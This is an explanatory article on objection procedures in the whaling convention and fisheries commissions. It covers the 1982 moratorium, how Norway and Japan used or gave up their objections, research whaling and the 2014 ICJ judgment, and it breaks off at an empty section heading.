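# Objection procedures in whaling and fisheries commissions, and how an AI agreement could limit opt-outs

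## What is an objection procedure, and why do treaties include one?

An objection procedure is a treaty clause that allows a member state to exempt itself from a new rule by sending formal notice, called an objection, within a fixed time. Treaties with such a clause usually set up a commission, a standing body on which every member has a vote, and empower it to adopt binding rules, called measures, such as catch limits or closed seasons. A member that objects to a measure in time is exempt from it, but stays in the treaty, keeps its vote and must still comply with everything else.

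The best-known objection procedure is Article V of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the treaty that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1982 the IWC voted to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, a decision now called the moratorium, and four governments objected. Many sea fisheries commissions have similar procedures. The drafters of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether to include one, since a few states account for most of the activity they would want to regulate.

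### Updating rules when states must consent

International law is based on consent, so a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Under the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment also binds only the parties that accept it. This causes little trouble for a treaty that rarely changes, such as one that fixes a border, but a treaty that sets each season's catch has to change almost every year, and each change would need a new round of acceptances.

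Under their 1937 agreement, whaling governments renegotiated the restrictions season by season, as New Zealand (2013) recounted in written observations to the International Court of Justice. The main article of the 1946 *Protocol Amending The 1937 International Agreement For The Regulation Of Whaling* replaced the words "season 1946-47" with "season 1947-48" and moved a set of dates forward by a year. Even these changes could not take effect until every party to the previous protocol had notified its acceptance. Ten governments had needed a separate *Supplementary Protocol Regarding The Entry Into Force Of The 1945 Protocol* for that previous protocol.

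A standing commission replaces the yearly conference, but the treaty's drafters still have to choose among three main ways for it to make decisions.

When a commission decides by consensus or unanimity, a rule passes only if every member agrees. No member faces a rule it rejected, but any member can veto a rule for everyone. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, reviewed eleven commissions and found one of this type, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission. It also described a deadlock in the southern bluefin tuna commission. From 1995, Japan asked its partners, Australia and New Zealand, to raise the total allowable catch, which is the most fish that all members together may take. They never agreed, and the old limit stayed in place. In 1998 Japan began what it called experimental fishing, and the other two took the matter to the International Tribunal for the Law of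 the Sea.

A majority vote that binds everyone avoids the deadlock. When states join, they consent to whatever the majority later adopts, and a member that loses a vote must comply or leave. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the phase-out schedules for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all parties. A government with a large industry at stake may prefer not to join on these terms.

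When a commission adopts measures by majority vote and members have a right to object, a member that opposes a measure can exempt itself but cannot stop the others from adopting it. A member that does not object is treated as having accepted the measure. FAO also saw the objection procedure as a partial way to prevent disputes, presumably because a member that can lawfully opt out has less reason to litigate.

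### Article V step by step

The Whaling Convention keeps its detailed rules in an annex called the Schedule. The Schedule is legally part of the treaty, but the IWC can amend it without a new conference. An amendment goes through these steps:

1. The IWC adopts it by three-quarters of the members voting. Abstentions do not count, so with thirty votes cast, twenty-three carry an amendment and eight defeat it.
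2. The IWC notifies every member government, and a period of ninety days begins. If nobody objects, the amendment takes effect for all of them when the period ends.
3. If any government objects within the ninety days, the amendment takes effect for nobody until another ninety days have passed.
4. During the additional ninety days any other government may object too. If an objection arrives near the end of this period, the others have thirty days from its receipt to respond, even if that takes them past the ninety.
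5. Once the last deadline has passed, the amendment binds every government that has not objected. It does not bind an objector unless and until the objector withdraws its objection.

An objecting government does not have to give reasons, submit to any review or adopt a substitute rule.

The initial ninety days let governments at home decide how to respond to a vote their delegates may have lost. In July 1949, soon after the IWC's first meeting, two British ministers sent their colleagues a memorandum, the Cabinet Office's *International Whaling Commission* (1949). They explained that the government could accept or reject the amendments within ninety days, and recommended accepting them.

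The 1982 amendments illustrate the timetable. The dates below come from the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982), except 2 February, which was calculated by counting the days. Paragraph 10(e) is the moratorium.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 1982 | The IWC's meeting in Brighton ends |
| 6 August 1982 | The IWC's secretary notifies member governments, and the ninety days begin |
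| 4 November 1982 | The initial ninety days end, with an objection to paragraph 10(e) on file |
| 5 November 1982 | Amendments without an objection take effect |
| 2 February 1983 | The additional ninety days end |
| 3 February 1983 | Paragraph 10(e) takes effect for all governments that have not objected |

The procedure ran separately for each amendment, so the objections to paragraph 10(e) did not delay the rest of the package. The thirty-day rule did not apply, but if an objection had arrived on 2 February, the other governments would have had until 4 March to respond.

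The delay had no effect in this case, because the zero limits applied only from the 1985/86 season. A delay matters more for annual limits. The Schedule opens the Antarctic season for most baleen whales on 12 December and closes it on 7 April. A limit that the IWC adopts in July for the coming season would normally take effect in November, but a single objection delays it until February, when the season is nearly half over. Any member can impose this delay on all the others at short notice. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951), Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales on 13 November 1951, four days before the deadline. The objection delayed the rule for every member.

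### Why later objectors get extra time

Article V does not explain the extra periods, but the likely reason is that whales are a shared stock. A government may be willing to restrain its fleet as long as its competitors do the same, but may reconsider once one of them announces that it will keep hunting. If the initial deadline were final, a government that had not objected by then would have to obey the limit while the objector took the whales that others had spared.

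Without the thirty-day rule, a government could wait until the last day of the additional period to object and leave its rivals no time to respond. Only objections that arrive within the additional ninety days trigger the rule, so the process cannot go on indefinitely. The final deadline falls at most 210 days after notification.

At least one government, Denmark, used the extra time. Iceland objected to a 1954 amendment within the initial period, which ended on 7 November, and Denmark objected afterwards. Another ninety days would have ended on 5 February 1955, but the amendment took effect on 24 February, according to the Falkland Islands National Archives' *Control of whaling international agreement*. The later date is consistent with a Danish objection in late January that started the thirty-day period. Denmark may have been reacting to Iceland, but that is a guess.

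### What an objection does, and how it ends

An objection can be narrow. The footnotes to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) list five governments that objected to a single sentence, which bans the non-explosive harpoon for minke whales. When the IWC created a Southern Ocean sanctuary in 1994, Japan objected only to its application to Antarctic minke whales.

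Objections also do not expire. Peru withdrew its objection to the moratorium in July 1983, less than six months after the paragraph imposing it took effect. Brazil kept its objection to the harpoon rule for about ten years. Russia still relies on the Soviet Union's objection to the moratorium. Withdrawing an objection appears to be irreversible, since Article V does not provide for objecting again once the deadlines have passed.

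Lawyers have disagreed about the legal status of IWC amendments. William Burke, a fisheries law specialist, wrote in 1994 that they are "more like recommendations", because they do not take effect on adoption and any member may object. Bowman (2008), in *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, rejects this and calls them "conditional obligations". He argues that a government that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it, but one that dislikes an amendment is bound unless it objects. The Convention also provides for recommendations separately, in Article VI. Bowman seems right, and the distinction matters in practice because a government that misses the deadline loses its right to object.

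A related disagreement arose when Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice over Japan's Antarctic whaling. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Owada*, Judge Hisashi Owada (2014) stressed that an IWC majority can bind a member only through the consent mechanism in Article V. New Zealand, which intervened in the case, described a system of collective regulation whose results the parties had agreed to abide by. Both accounts fit the treaty's text, but Owada treats the right to object as the foundation of the system, while New Zealand treats it as a qualification to a general duty to follow the IWC's decisions.

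### Other ways out

An opt-out is any lawful way for a state to avoid a measure, and an objection is one kind. The Whaling Convention's members have used three other kinds.

- A reservation is a statement that a state makes on joining, to exclude or change the effect of a provision. Overheid.nl's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Chile ratified in 1979 with a reservation protecting its sovereign rights. A state that joins late has missed the deadline for objecting to existing measures, so a reservation is the only comparable tool open to it.
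- A special permit is a licence under Article VIII that a government issues to its own nationals to kill whales for research. The government sets the number itself, and the catch limits do not apply to these whales, whether or not the government ever objected to the limits.
- Withdrawal means leaving the treaty altogether. Under Article XI, a government that gives notice by 1 January is out on 30 June. Any other member then has a month from receiving a copy of the notice to give notice too and leave on the same date, so here as well the drafters gave the remaining members time to react to a departure.

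### Why the drafters accepted the clause

Fourteen governments sent delegates to the Washington whaling conference of November 1946. According to *International Whaling Conference, 1946*, a short note by the British whale biologist N. A. Mackintosh, the conference left the existing rules essentially unchanged but created a commission with the power to amend them. The rules needed review every year as knowledge of whales improved and as stocks and economic conditions changed, and a commission could adjust them without a full conference. Mackintosh mentions the right to object in half a sentence and gives no reason for it. New Zealand's history of the negotiation does not discuss the right.

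The motive must therefore be inferred. Earlier agreements had been badly weakened because some whaling states stayed out of them. According to New Zealand, the 1931 convention had twenty-eight parties, but several countries that were actively whaling did not join, and some major whaling nations, including Japan, did not join the 1937 agreement. In 1938 a British minister complained that regulation could not work so long as other governments "stand aside". A commission that could overrule its members would have given such governments another reason to stay out.

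Under Article X, the Convention could not enter into force without ratification by the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so any one of the five could have prevented the commission from existing. The right to object looks like a way to reassure governments in that position, as do other parts of Article V, which bar the IWC from assigning quotas to particular factory ships or land stations and require it to take the interests of the whaling industry into account.

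It is plausible, then, that the whaling states wanted the clause as a condition of joining. But each whaling government had always had to accept a new rule before it could be bound by it, and the drafters may simply have kept that requirement. In that case, it was the whaling states that conceded something in 1946, by agreeing that silence for ninety days would count as consent.

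## How has Norway gone on whaling under the moratorium?

Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982 and has never withdrawn its objection, so the zero catch limits do not bind it. It paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season, resumed in 1993 and has set its own quotas since then. From 1993 to 2026 its whalers killed about 17,300 minke whales, the only species Norway lets them hunt.

### The text and the vote

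Paragraph 10(e) sets catch limits "for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks" at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season for fleets on the open sea and the 1986 season for coastal whaling. The zero limits have no end date. The paragraph also commits the IWC to keep the rule under review on the best scientific advice. "By 1990 at the latest" the IWC was to assess how the decision had affected the whales and to consider changing the rule and setting other limits, but it did not have to adopt any.

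Seychelles proposed this wording. A staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) explains that opponents of whaling preferred zero limits to a simple ban because the whaling states would need a three-quarters majority for a new limit on any stock they wanted to hunt again. The three-year delay was meant to give the industry time to wind down, and it reassured governments that feared the whaling states would leave the IWC all at once.

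The IWC adopted the paragraph on 23 July 1982 by twenty-five votes to seven, with five abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. Two more votes against would have defeated the proposal, though the staff report calls the margin comfortable. The opponents of whaling had only recently gained this majority. The IWC had about twenty members during the 1970s, and eighteen more countries joined between 1980 and 1982, most of them sympathetic to a ban.

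The ban's supporters also made a concession on the next season's quotas. A preparatory committee had recommended very low limits for 1983, and the supporters agreed to abstain while the whaling states voted to raise most of them back up, by about 6,000 whales in total. Some delegates argued that low quotas would provoke many objections, but the supporters obtained no promise from the whaling states not to object.

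Norway's commissioner, Tresselt, had warned the meeting that Norway would use the objection procedure if the IWC adopted a ban without scientific grounds. He cited Article V, which requires amendments to be based on scientific findings, and pointed out that the Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban. Switzerland abstained partly because it shared Norway's doubt about the scientific grounds. Supporters of the ban replied that the science was too poor to justify continued hunting. The Seychelles commissioner said some countries had withheld data from the Scientific Committee or falsified it.

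### What became of the four objections

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium within the time limit. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted against it but did not object, so it bound them.

Peru was the first of the four objecting countries to give up its objection. Reporting from the IWC's 1983 meeting in *Whaling nations break ranks as end in sight*, Dekker wrote that Peru agreed to withdraw its objection in return for keeping its quota of Bryde's whales for 1984, with a slight cut for 1985. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership and its objection. Paragraph 10(e) binds neither Russia nor Norway, according to footnotes in the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule*. Of the four, only Norway still hunts commercially under its objection.

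### Norway's second objection

Norway's 1982 objection covered only paragraph 10(e), and the IWC had other ways to restrict the Norwegian hunt. In 1983 it cut the quota for Norway's main minke stock from 1,690 to 635, on the advice of its Scientific Committee. In 1985 it classified the north-east Atlantic minke whales as a protection stock. The Schedule defines this as a stock more than 10 per cent below the level that would give the largest sustainable catch, and paragraph 10(c) forbids all commercial whaling on such stocks. Norway had not objected to that paragraph, so the classification would have ended its hunt even though the moratorium did not apply to Norway.

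Norway therefore objected to the classification as well. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, notes that the classification took effect on 30 January 1986 but does not bind Norway.

The evidence for the classification was weak, and nobody had a reliable count of the stock at the time. Biuw and Øien (2026), in *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, the yearly minke whale advice from Norway's Institute of Marine Research, explain that scientists in the 1980s relied mostly on the number of whales caught for a given hunting effort. The Scientific Committee found the Norwegian figures worrying, but researchers later discredited the method because the catch rate does not fall in proportion to the stock. That does not show that the stock was healthy. Whalers can keep up their catch rate while a stock declines, so the method may well have made the stock look healthier than it was.

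### American pressure and the pause

American law allows the president to embargo fish products from a country once the secretary of commerce certifies that its whaling "diminishes the effectiveness" of the IWC's conservation programme. The secretary can certify a country that has not broken any treaty obligation. The United States has certified Norway at least four times but has never imposed an embargo.

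The first certification came on 9 June 1986, when Norway was hunting minke whales from two stocks with zero catch limits and had given no sign that it would comply. On 3 July it announced that it would suspend commercial whaling after the 1987 season and set that year's quota below the 1986 quota of 400. Reagan (1986), in *Message to the Congress on Norwegian Noncompliance With the International Whaling Commission*, accepted that Norway's two objections freed it from any treaty obligation to observe the zero limits. He imposed no sanctions because Norway had promised to stop, and said he assumed it would not resume without the IWC's approval. The certification was to stay in force until Norway withdrew its objections or the IWC reopened the hunt.

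The announcement came less than four weeks after the certification, so the threat of an embargo probably had some influence. But Norway kept both objections, so it could resume whaling at any time without anyone's permission. If it had withdrawn them, it probably could not have renewed them.

The government called the stop temporary and used it to fund research on whether the stock could support a hunt. Norwegian scientists developed ways to count whales from ships without relying on catch data. The government also issued special permits to kill minke whales for research. The United States certified Norway over these permits in October 1990 and again in October 1992, according to letters in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990, 1992). Both letters cited IWC resolutions on the Norwegian research.

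Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, shortly after the IWC had decided to continue the moratorium, and the United States certified Norway again on 5 August. In October, Clinton (1993), in *Message to the Congress on Whaling Activities of Norway*, wrote that the hunt was serious enough to justify sanctions. He ordered a list of Norwegian seafood products that an embargo could cover, but delayed any embargo until "all good faith efforts" to persuade Norway had failed. He argued that the American interest lay in protecting the IWC and its rules, and that persuasion was more likely to do this. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland responded that Norway would set no quota for 1994 until after the next IWC meeting in May, according to Down To Earth's *Reprieve for Norway*. Norway then set a quota of 319 whales for that year, and its whalers killed 280.

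The IWC also passed several resolutions during the 1990s calling on Norway to reconsider its objection and halt the hunt. The resolutions were only recommendations, and Norway's total quota rose from 232 whales in 1995 to 671 in 1998.

### How Norway sets its own quota

Norway had no duty to replace the limits it rejected, but it adopted the Revised Management Procedure as a substitute. The IWC's Scientific Committee developed this procedure to calculate safe catch limits, but the IWC has never used it to set a commercial limit above zero.

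The procedure needs data on past catches and regular estimates of the number of whales. Norwegian researchers sail along set lines and count the whales they see, covering the hunting grounds over six years. The Scientific Committee reviews each estimate and has approved those that Norway uses. A formula called the Catch Limit Algorithm then turns the data into a base quota, which stays the same each year until the next calculation. To check that the formula is safe, scientists run it on many simulated whale populations that differ in how fast the whales reproduce, how the stocks divide and how people hunt them.

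Norway sets its quotas with the IWC's formula, but not at the tuning level the IWC chose. The tuning level is the share of its natural maximum at which the stock should settle after a hundred years of hunting, and choosing it is a matter of policy. The Scientific Committee offered 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72, all of which it considered cautious enough. The IWC chose 0.72, which leaves more whales in the sea and allows smaller catches. Norway began close to 0.72 but later moved to 0.60, the level expected to give the largest long-term catch.

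### The 2026 quota and the unused whales

Norway hunts in two areas. Area E covers the North Sea, the Norwegian Sea, the Barents Sea and the waters around Svalbard, and has a base quota of 664 whales a year for 2022 to 2027. The area around the island of Jan Mayen, called CM, has a base quota of 253. The two quotas total 917 whales a year.

The 2026 quota is much higher because Norway adds unused quota from earlier years, which the procedure allows within each six-year period. The figures for area E below are from Biuw and Øien.

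| Year | Base quota | Whales killed | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 664 | 581 | 83 |
| 2023 | 664 | 507 | 157 |
| 2024 | 664 | 415 | 249 |
| 2025 | 664 | 429 | 235 |
| Total unused | | | 724 |

The quota for area E is 1,388 whales, made up of the base quota of 664 and the 724 carried over from unused quota. Jan Mayen, where nothing is carried over, adds 253, for a total of 1,641. *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, by ORCA, a charity that campaigns for whales and dolphins, reports that the government adopted this figure on the institute's advice. It also notes the government's explanation that the increase of 235 over the previous year was largely administrative. The increase matches the unused quota from 2025 exactly.

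The whalers killed 418 whales in 2026, according to RTL's *Norwegen* (2026), which was about a quarter of the quota. If all of these came from area E and the government keeps the same method, the 2027 quota will rise to 1,887.

The catch is low because the industry is small. Moan, Biuw and colleagues (2025) record in *Sjøpattedyrutvalget 2025*, the report of Norway's advisory board on marine mammals, that ten boats took part in 2025 and that three of them took 65 per cent of the catch. Up to thirty boats used to take part each year, according to High North News' *Increased Norwegian Quota for the Minke Whale* (2025), and whalers now earn only about 21 to 28 million kroner a year from the first sale of the catch. Moan, Biuw and colleagues suggest that the whales may also have moved east into Russian waters, where Norwegian boats cannot follow.

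The advisory board did not support the quota of 1,641. The Scientific Committee had tested carry-over only within small areas, whereas Norway pools four of them into area E and carries over the total. Biuw and Øien acknowledge that nobody has tested this in simulations and that it may not be sustainable. The board worried that whalers might leave large numbers unused for several years and then take them all near the end of the period. Some members thought this too unlikely to matter, but the board still recommended carrying over only the 235 whales from 2025, which would have given a quota of 1,152. The institute preferred to keep the current method for 2026, ask the Scientific Committee for new simulations and consider changes before the next base quota applies in 2028.

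### Norway's case and its critics

Norway objected in time, as Article V entitled it to, so neither the moratorium nor the protection-stock classification binds it. The American government accepted this even while threatening an embargo.

Norway's scientific case for whaling has become stronger since 1982. Norway argued then that the IWC had no scientific basis for a ban on all stocks, but it had no good count of its own minke whales. Its latest approved estimate, from surveys between 2014 and 2019, is about 104,700 whales in area E. The 2025 catch was about 0.4 per cent of that, and the estimates have been stable since the late 1990s. Marianne Sivertsen Næss, the fisheries minister, calls the hunt sustainable and strictly regulated. She also says that whales eat so much fish that hunting them "contributes to balance in the ocean", but stock estimates alone do not support that broader claim.

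Critics do not usually accuse Norway of breaking the treaty. Clinton complained that commercial whaling had no credible management and monitoring system that all sides had agreed on. A government that sets its own quota can adopt the parts of the IWC's science that suit it, as Norway did when it changed the tuning level. Conservation groups also reject the description of the 2026 increase as administrative. CMSCOMS's *NGOs condemn Norway’s increased whale quota* (2026) reports that they see it as a way to make commercial hunting seem normal.

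The present hunt seems to pose little danger to the stock. The stronger criticism is that the safeguards depend on Norway's own decisions. In 2025, for example, the institute carried out no dedicated whale survey, partly because of budget cuts. Researchers instead counted whales from ships on mackerel and ecosystem cruises, using one observation platform where earlier surveys had used two. As a result, they can no longer correct properly for whales that observers miss. Coverage of Russian waters was also poor. If Norway follows the procedure strictly, these gaps should lower the next estimate and therefore the quota. The advisory board has asked for survey methods that remain comparable from year to year, but no other state can require Norway to pay for them.

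### Selling whale meat to Japan

Norway's objection under the Whaling Convention allows it to hunt, but exports fall under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). CITES bans international trade for mainly commercial purposes in the species on its Appendix I. Seychelles, which had proposed the moratorium, also proposed adding the whale populations with zero IWC catch limits to Appendix I from 1 January 1986, except for the West Greenland population. CITES members agreed, and the trade ban for most minke whales began in the same year as the moratorium.

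CITES has its own opt-out, called a reservation. A state can enter a reservation on a species when it joins, or within ninety days after the members vote to list the species. A reservation made after a vote works much like an IWC objection. Under either kind of reservation, the other members treat the state as a non-member for trade in that species.

Norway and Japan both hold reservations to the CITES ban on commercial trade in minke whales, so neither is obliged under CITES to block the trade between them. CITES members without a reservation must still apply the ban, and buyers there cannot lawfully import the meat for commercial purposes. Norwegian exporters can therefore sell only to the few countries that have also opted out or never joined CITES.

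### The moratorium after Hobart

The IWC met in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, with all eighty-nine member governments present. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored it. St Lucia, like Antigua and Barbuda, had voted for the moratorium in 1982. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, although it was not a co-sponsor (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The members approved a Hobart Declaration to mark the IWC's eightieth anniversary and left the moratorium in paragraph 10(e) unchanged.

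The resolution could not have raised any catch limit even if it had passed, because that requires an amendment to the Schedule. If all eighty-nine members vote, an amendment needs sixty-seven votes, so twenty-three can block it. The same rule also protects supporters of whaling from new restrictions. For example, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed in Hobart, as it had at several earlier meetings.

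## Why did Japan give up its objection and later leave the commission?

Japan gave up its objection to the moratorium mainly because the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights in American waters. It promised in 1984 to stop commercial whaling and withdrew the objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. By then it had lost the fishing rights anyway. For the next three decades it killed whales under special permits. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014, and the IWC rejected its reform proposal in 2018. Japan then left the Whaling Convention, and since July 2019 it has hunted commercially in its own waters.

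### Two American laws

The Pelly Amendment of 1971 authorizes the import ban that the United States later threatened to impose on Norway. Congress passed it in response to objections under a different treaty. The commission for the north-west Atlantic fisheries had set zero quotas for high-seas salmon in 1969, and Denmark, Germany and Norway had opted out. The Supreme Court described this history in a 1986 opinion, available on the legal database Justia. In the years after 1971, the secretary of commerce certified countries five times for undermining IWC quotas. No president imposed an embargo, but each time the threat of one led to a promise to comply.

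Congress wanted a more automatic penalty, so in 1979 it passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, which deals only with whaling. Foreign fleets could fish within 200 miles of the American coast only if the United States allocated them a share of the catch. Once the secretary certifies a country over its whaling, the government must cut that country's share by at least half. If the certification lasts more than a year, the country permanently loses the suspended share and receives no new one until the certification ends. The president has no choice about the cut, but the secretary still decides whether to certify.

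Neither law requires the other country to have broken a treaty. Sumi, a Japanese professor of international law who sympathised with the whalers, argued in *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (1989) that this made the sanctions unlawful. He reasoned that a state may retaliate against an illegal act, but that a country which has objected in time has committed none. He also doubted that world trade rules allowed an embargo on fish as a way to conserve whales. His case seems weaker on fishing rights, because a coastal state that shares its surplus fish has considerable freedom to choose who gets it. By contrast, an American appeals court held that nothing in the Whaling Convention stops members from putting pressure on an objector.

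According to Sumi, it was the United States that had proposed the objection clause when governments drafted the Convention.

### The 1984 deal

In 1984 Japan had two objections on file, one to the moratorium and one, made in November 1981, to a zero limit on sperm whales in the western North Pacific. The IWC had relaxed that limit for two seasons, allowing 450 whales and then 400, but that exception was running out. Japanese whalers could keep hunting sperm whales without breaching the treaty, but the United States could then punish Japan's much larger fishing industry.

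On 13 November 1984 Japan's chargé d'affaires in Washington and the commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, exchanged letters with these terms:

- Japan would withdraw its sperm whale objection. It could still take up to 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 coastal seasons and 200 in each of the next two.
- Japan would also withdraw its objection to the moratorium and end all commercial whaling by 1 April 1988.
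- As long as Japan kept these promises, the United States would not certify it under either law.

The Americans promised only not to impose a penalty. They did not guarantee Japan any amount of fish.

Conservation groups had sued Baldrige five days earlier to force him to certify Japan. They argued that he had no discretion, because any catch above an IWC limit necessarily weakens the IWC's programme. A district court agreed in March 1985, and the appeals court upheld its order. Japan then said it would carry out the second half of the bargain, withdrawing its objection to the moratorium, only if the American government got the order reversed. Otherwise, it would be giving up whaling and suffering the sanctions as well.

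The Supreme Court reversed the order on 30 June 1986, by five votes to four, in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society*. The U.S. Department of Justice had stressed in its *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners* that the whaling was temporary, limited and tied to a complete stop. Justice Byron White, for the majority, noted that Congress had not defined "diminish the effectiveness" of the Convention and could easily have required certification for every excess catch. He also pointed out that Japan was not in breach, because the Convention allows members to opt out. The secretary could therefore reasonably prefer a firm promise to stop in 1988 over sanctions that Japan might have defied. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought Congress had passed the 1979 law precisely to stop the government from making such bargains.

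### What Japan gave up and what it kept

With the order gone, Japan carried out its promise. The International Whaling Commission records three dates on which the withdrawal took effect.

| Date | Commercial whaling covered |
|---|---|
| 1 May 1987 | Whaling by fleets on the open sea |
| 1 October 1987 | Coastal whaling for minke and Bryde's whales |
| 1 April 1988 | Coastal whaling for sperm whales |

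The first date came just after the Antarctic season ended, so the fleet could finish its last commercial expedition, on which it took 1,941 minke whales. The objection had given Japan two Antarctic seasons beyond the start of the moratorium.

Japan did not keep its fishing access. On 10 February 1988 Baldrige's successor, William Verity, certified Japan after all, this time over research whaling. President Reagan applied the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment in April, but Sumi reports that Japan's share of the catch in American waters was already zero that year. Reagan did not impose an import ban.

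Japan probably lost its share of the catch in American waters because the American fishing industry grew. American law offered foreign fleets only the fish that American boats could not catch, and by the late 1980s little was left over. Sumi suspected that the United States was using whales as an excuse to keep Japanese boats out, but the sanction cannot explain the loss because Japan's share had reached zero before Verity acted. The access that the deal was meant to protect lasted less than four years, although the deal may have spared Japan an earlier cut or an embargo.

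Japan could not reinstate its objection, because the deadlines for objecting to the moratorium had passed in February 1983 and nothing in Article V allows a government to restore an objection it has withdrawn. If the IWC amended the moratorium paragraph again, Japan could object to the new amendment, but the existing zero limits would still bind it. Japan had given up an exemption with no end date in return for protection of a fishing share that the United States could reduce for other reasons.

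Japan may have expected the loss to be temporary. Sumi wrote that Japan awaited the review due by 1990 "in strong expectation", but Japan never came close to winning the three-quarters majority needed for new limits.

### Whaling for research

Japan could still issue special permits under Article VIII, which applies "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". The switch to research whaling took a few months. The Institute of Cetacean Research, a non-profit that would run the hunt under contract with the government, opened on 30 October 1987. The company that had run the commercial fleet dissolved on 27 November, and a research ship left for the Antarctic on 23 December.

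Japan originally planned to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It said it needed the whales to estimate how death rates vary with age, which would help the IWC review the moratorium. The IWC's Scientific Committee split over the plan. Supporters argued that some of the data could come only from dead whales, because it required samples such as ovaries, stomach contents and the ear plugs that show a whale's age. Opponents replied that scientists could study the stocks' identity and the number of young whales joining them without killing any whales.

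The IWC adopted a British resolution asking Japan not to issue the permits. Japan scaled the plan down to 300 minke whales and no sperm whales, and called it a feasibility study. In February 1988 the members voted by post to ask Japan to stop, nineteen to six with two abstentions, but the ship was already at sea and the request was only a recommendation.

Japan went on to run six main programmes.

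| Programme | Area | Period | Planned catch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | Antarctic | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 300 minke whales, later 400 |
| JARPN and JARPN II | North Pacific | 1994 to 2016 | 100 minke whales at first; later 220 minke, 100 sei, 50 Bryde's and 10 sperm whales |
| JARPA II | Antarctic | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales |
| NEWREP-A | Antarctic | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 minke whales |
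| NEWREP-NP | North Pacific | 2017 to 2019 | 170 minke and 134 sei whales |

Critics often cited the sale of the meat as proof that the research was a cover for commercial whaling. The sales are weaker evidence than they seem, because Article VIII requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable. Sumi adds that any profit had to go back into the research. The size of the programmes was harder to defend, and it became a central issue when the dispute reached a court.

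### The 2014 judgment

Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in the International Court of Justice on 31 May 2010, and New Zealand intervened. Sumi had once called the court "the best recourse" for Japan, confident that Article VIII gave each government an absolute right to issue permits.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits for JARPA II fell outside Article VIII. It accepted that a government has some discretion over permits, but not that the government's own opinion settles whether the killing is for research. The Court applied a test with two parts:

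1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If so, is the killing "for purposes of" that research? This depends on whether the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

The test is objective, so the Court did not have to decide whether Japanese officials had a hidden commercial motive. It also did not have to judge whether the research was valuable.

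JARPA II passed the first part. For the second, the judges examined how Japan had chosen its methods and the number of whales to kill. They found little sign that Japan had seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, Australia's case drew on its large body of research using satellite tags, small skin samples, photographs and sound recordings.

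The catch targets were also hard to justify. Japan had doubled the minke target from the previous programme, although the two programmes had much in common, and had started the new one before the IWC's scientists could review the earlier results. The planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information Japan wanted. Catches fell far short of the plan. By 2013 whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales and eighteen fin whales but no humpbacks, and in the 2012/13 season they took only 103 minke whales. Japan blamed this largely on protest ships, but it kept the targets and said the smaller catches would still give useful results. The Court took this as a sign that the targets had been higher than the research needed. It also noted that the programme had produced only two peer-reviewed papers since 2005, based on nine whales.

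ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, a summary by a network of environmental lawyers, quotes the central finding that the evidence did not establish that the whaling program's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated objectives. Article VIII therefore did not protect the program, so the ordinary rules of the Schedule applied, and Japan had violated three of them.

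Japan had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium, so its minke catches broke the zero limits. It had kept its objection to applying the Southern Ocean sanctuary to minke whales, so the Court found a breach of the sanctuary only for fin whales. If Japan had also kept its objection to the moratorium, the minke hunt would probably have been lawful even without a scientific purpose.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and grant no more (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*). The ruling did not cover the North Pacific hunt or forbid future whaling that met the Convention's requirements (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

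Japan complied and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It then designed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales, and resumed hunting a year later. In October 2015 it also changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about the living resources of the sea. Australia had relied on that declaration to bring its case, so it could not bring a second one in the same way. Japan was still bound by the rules on special permits, but it had made them much harder for another state to enforce in court.

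### The failed reform and the exit

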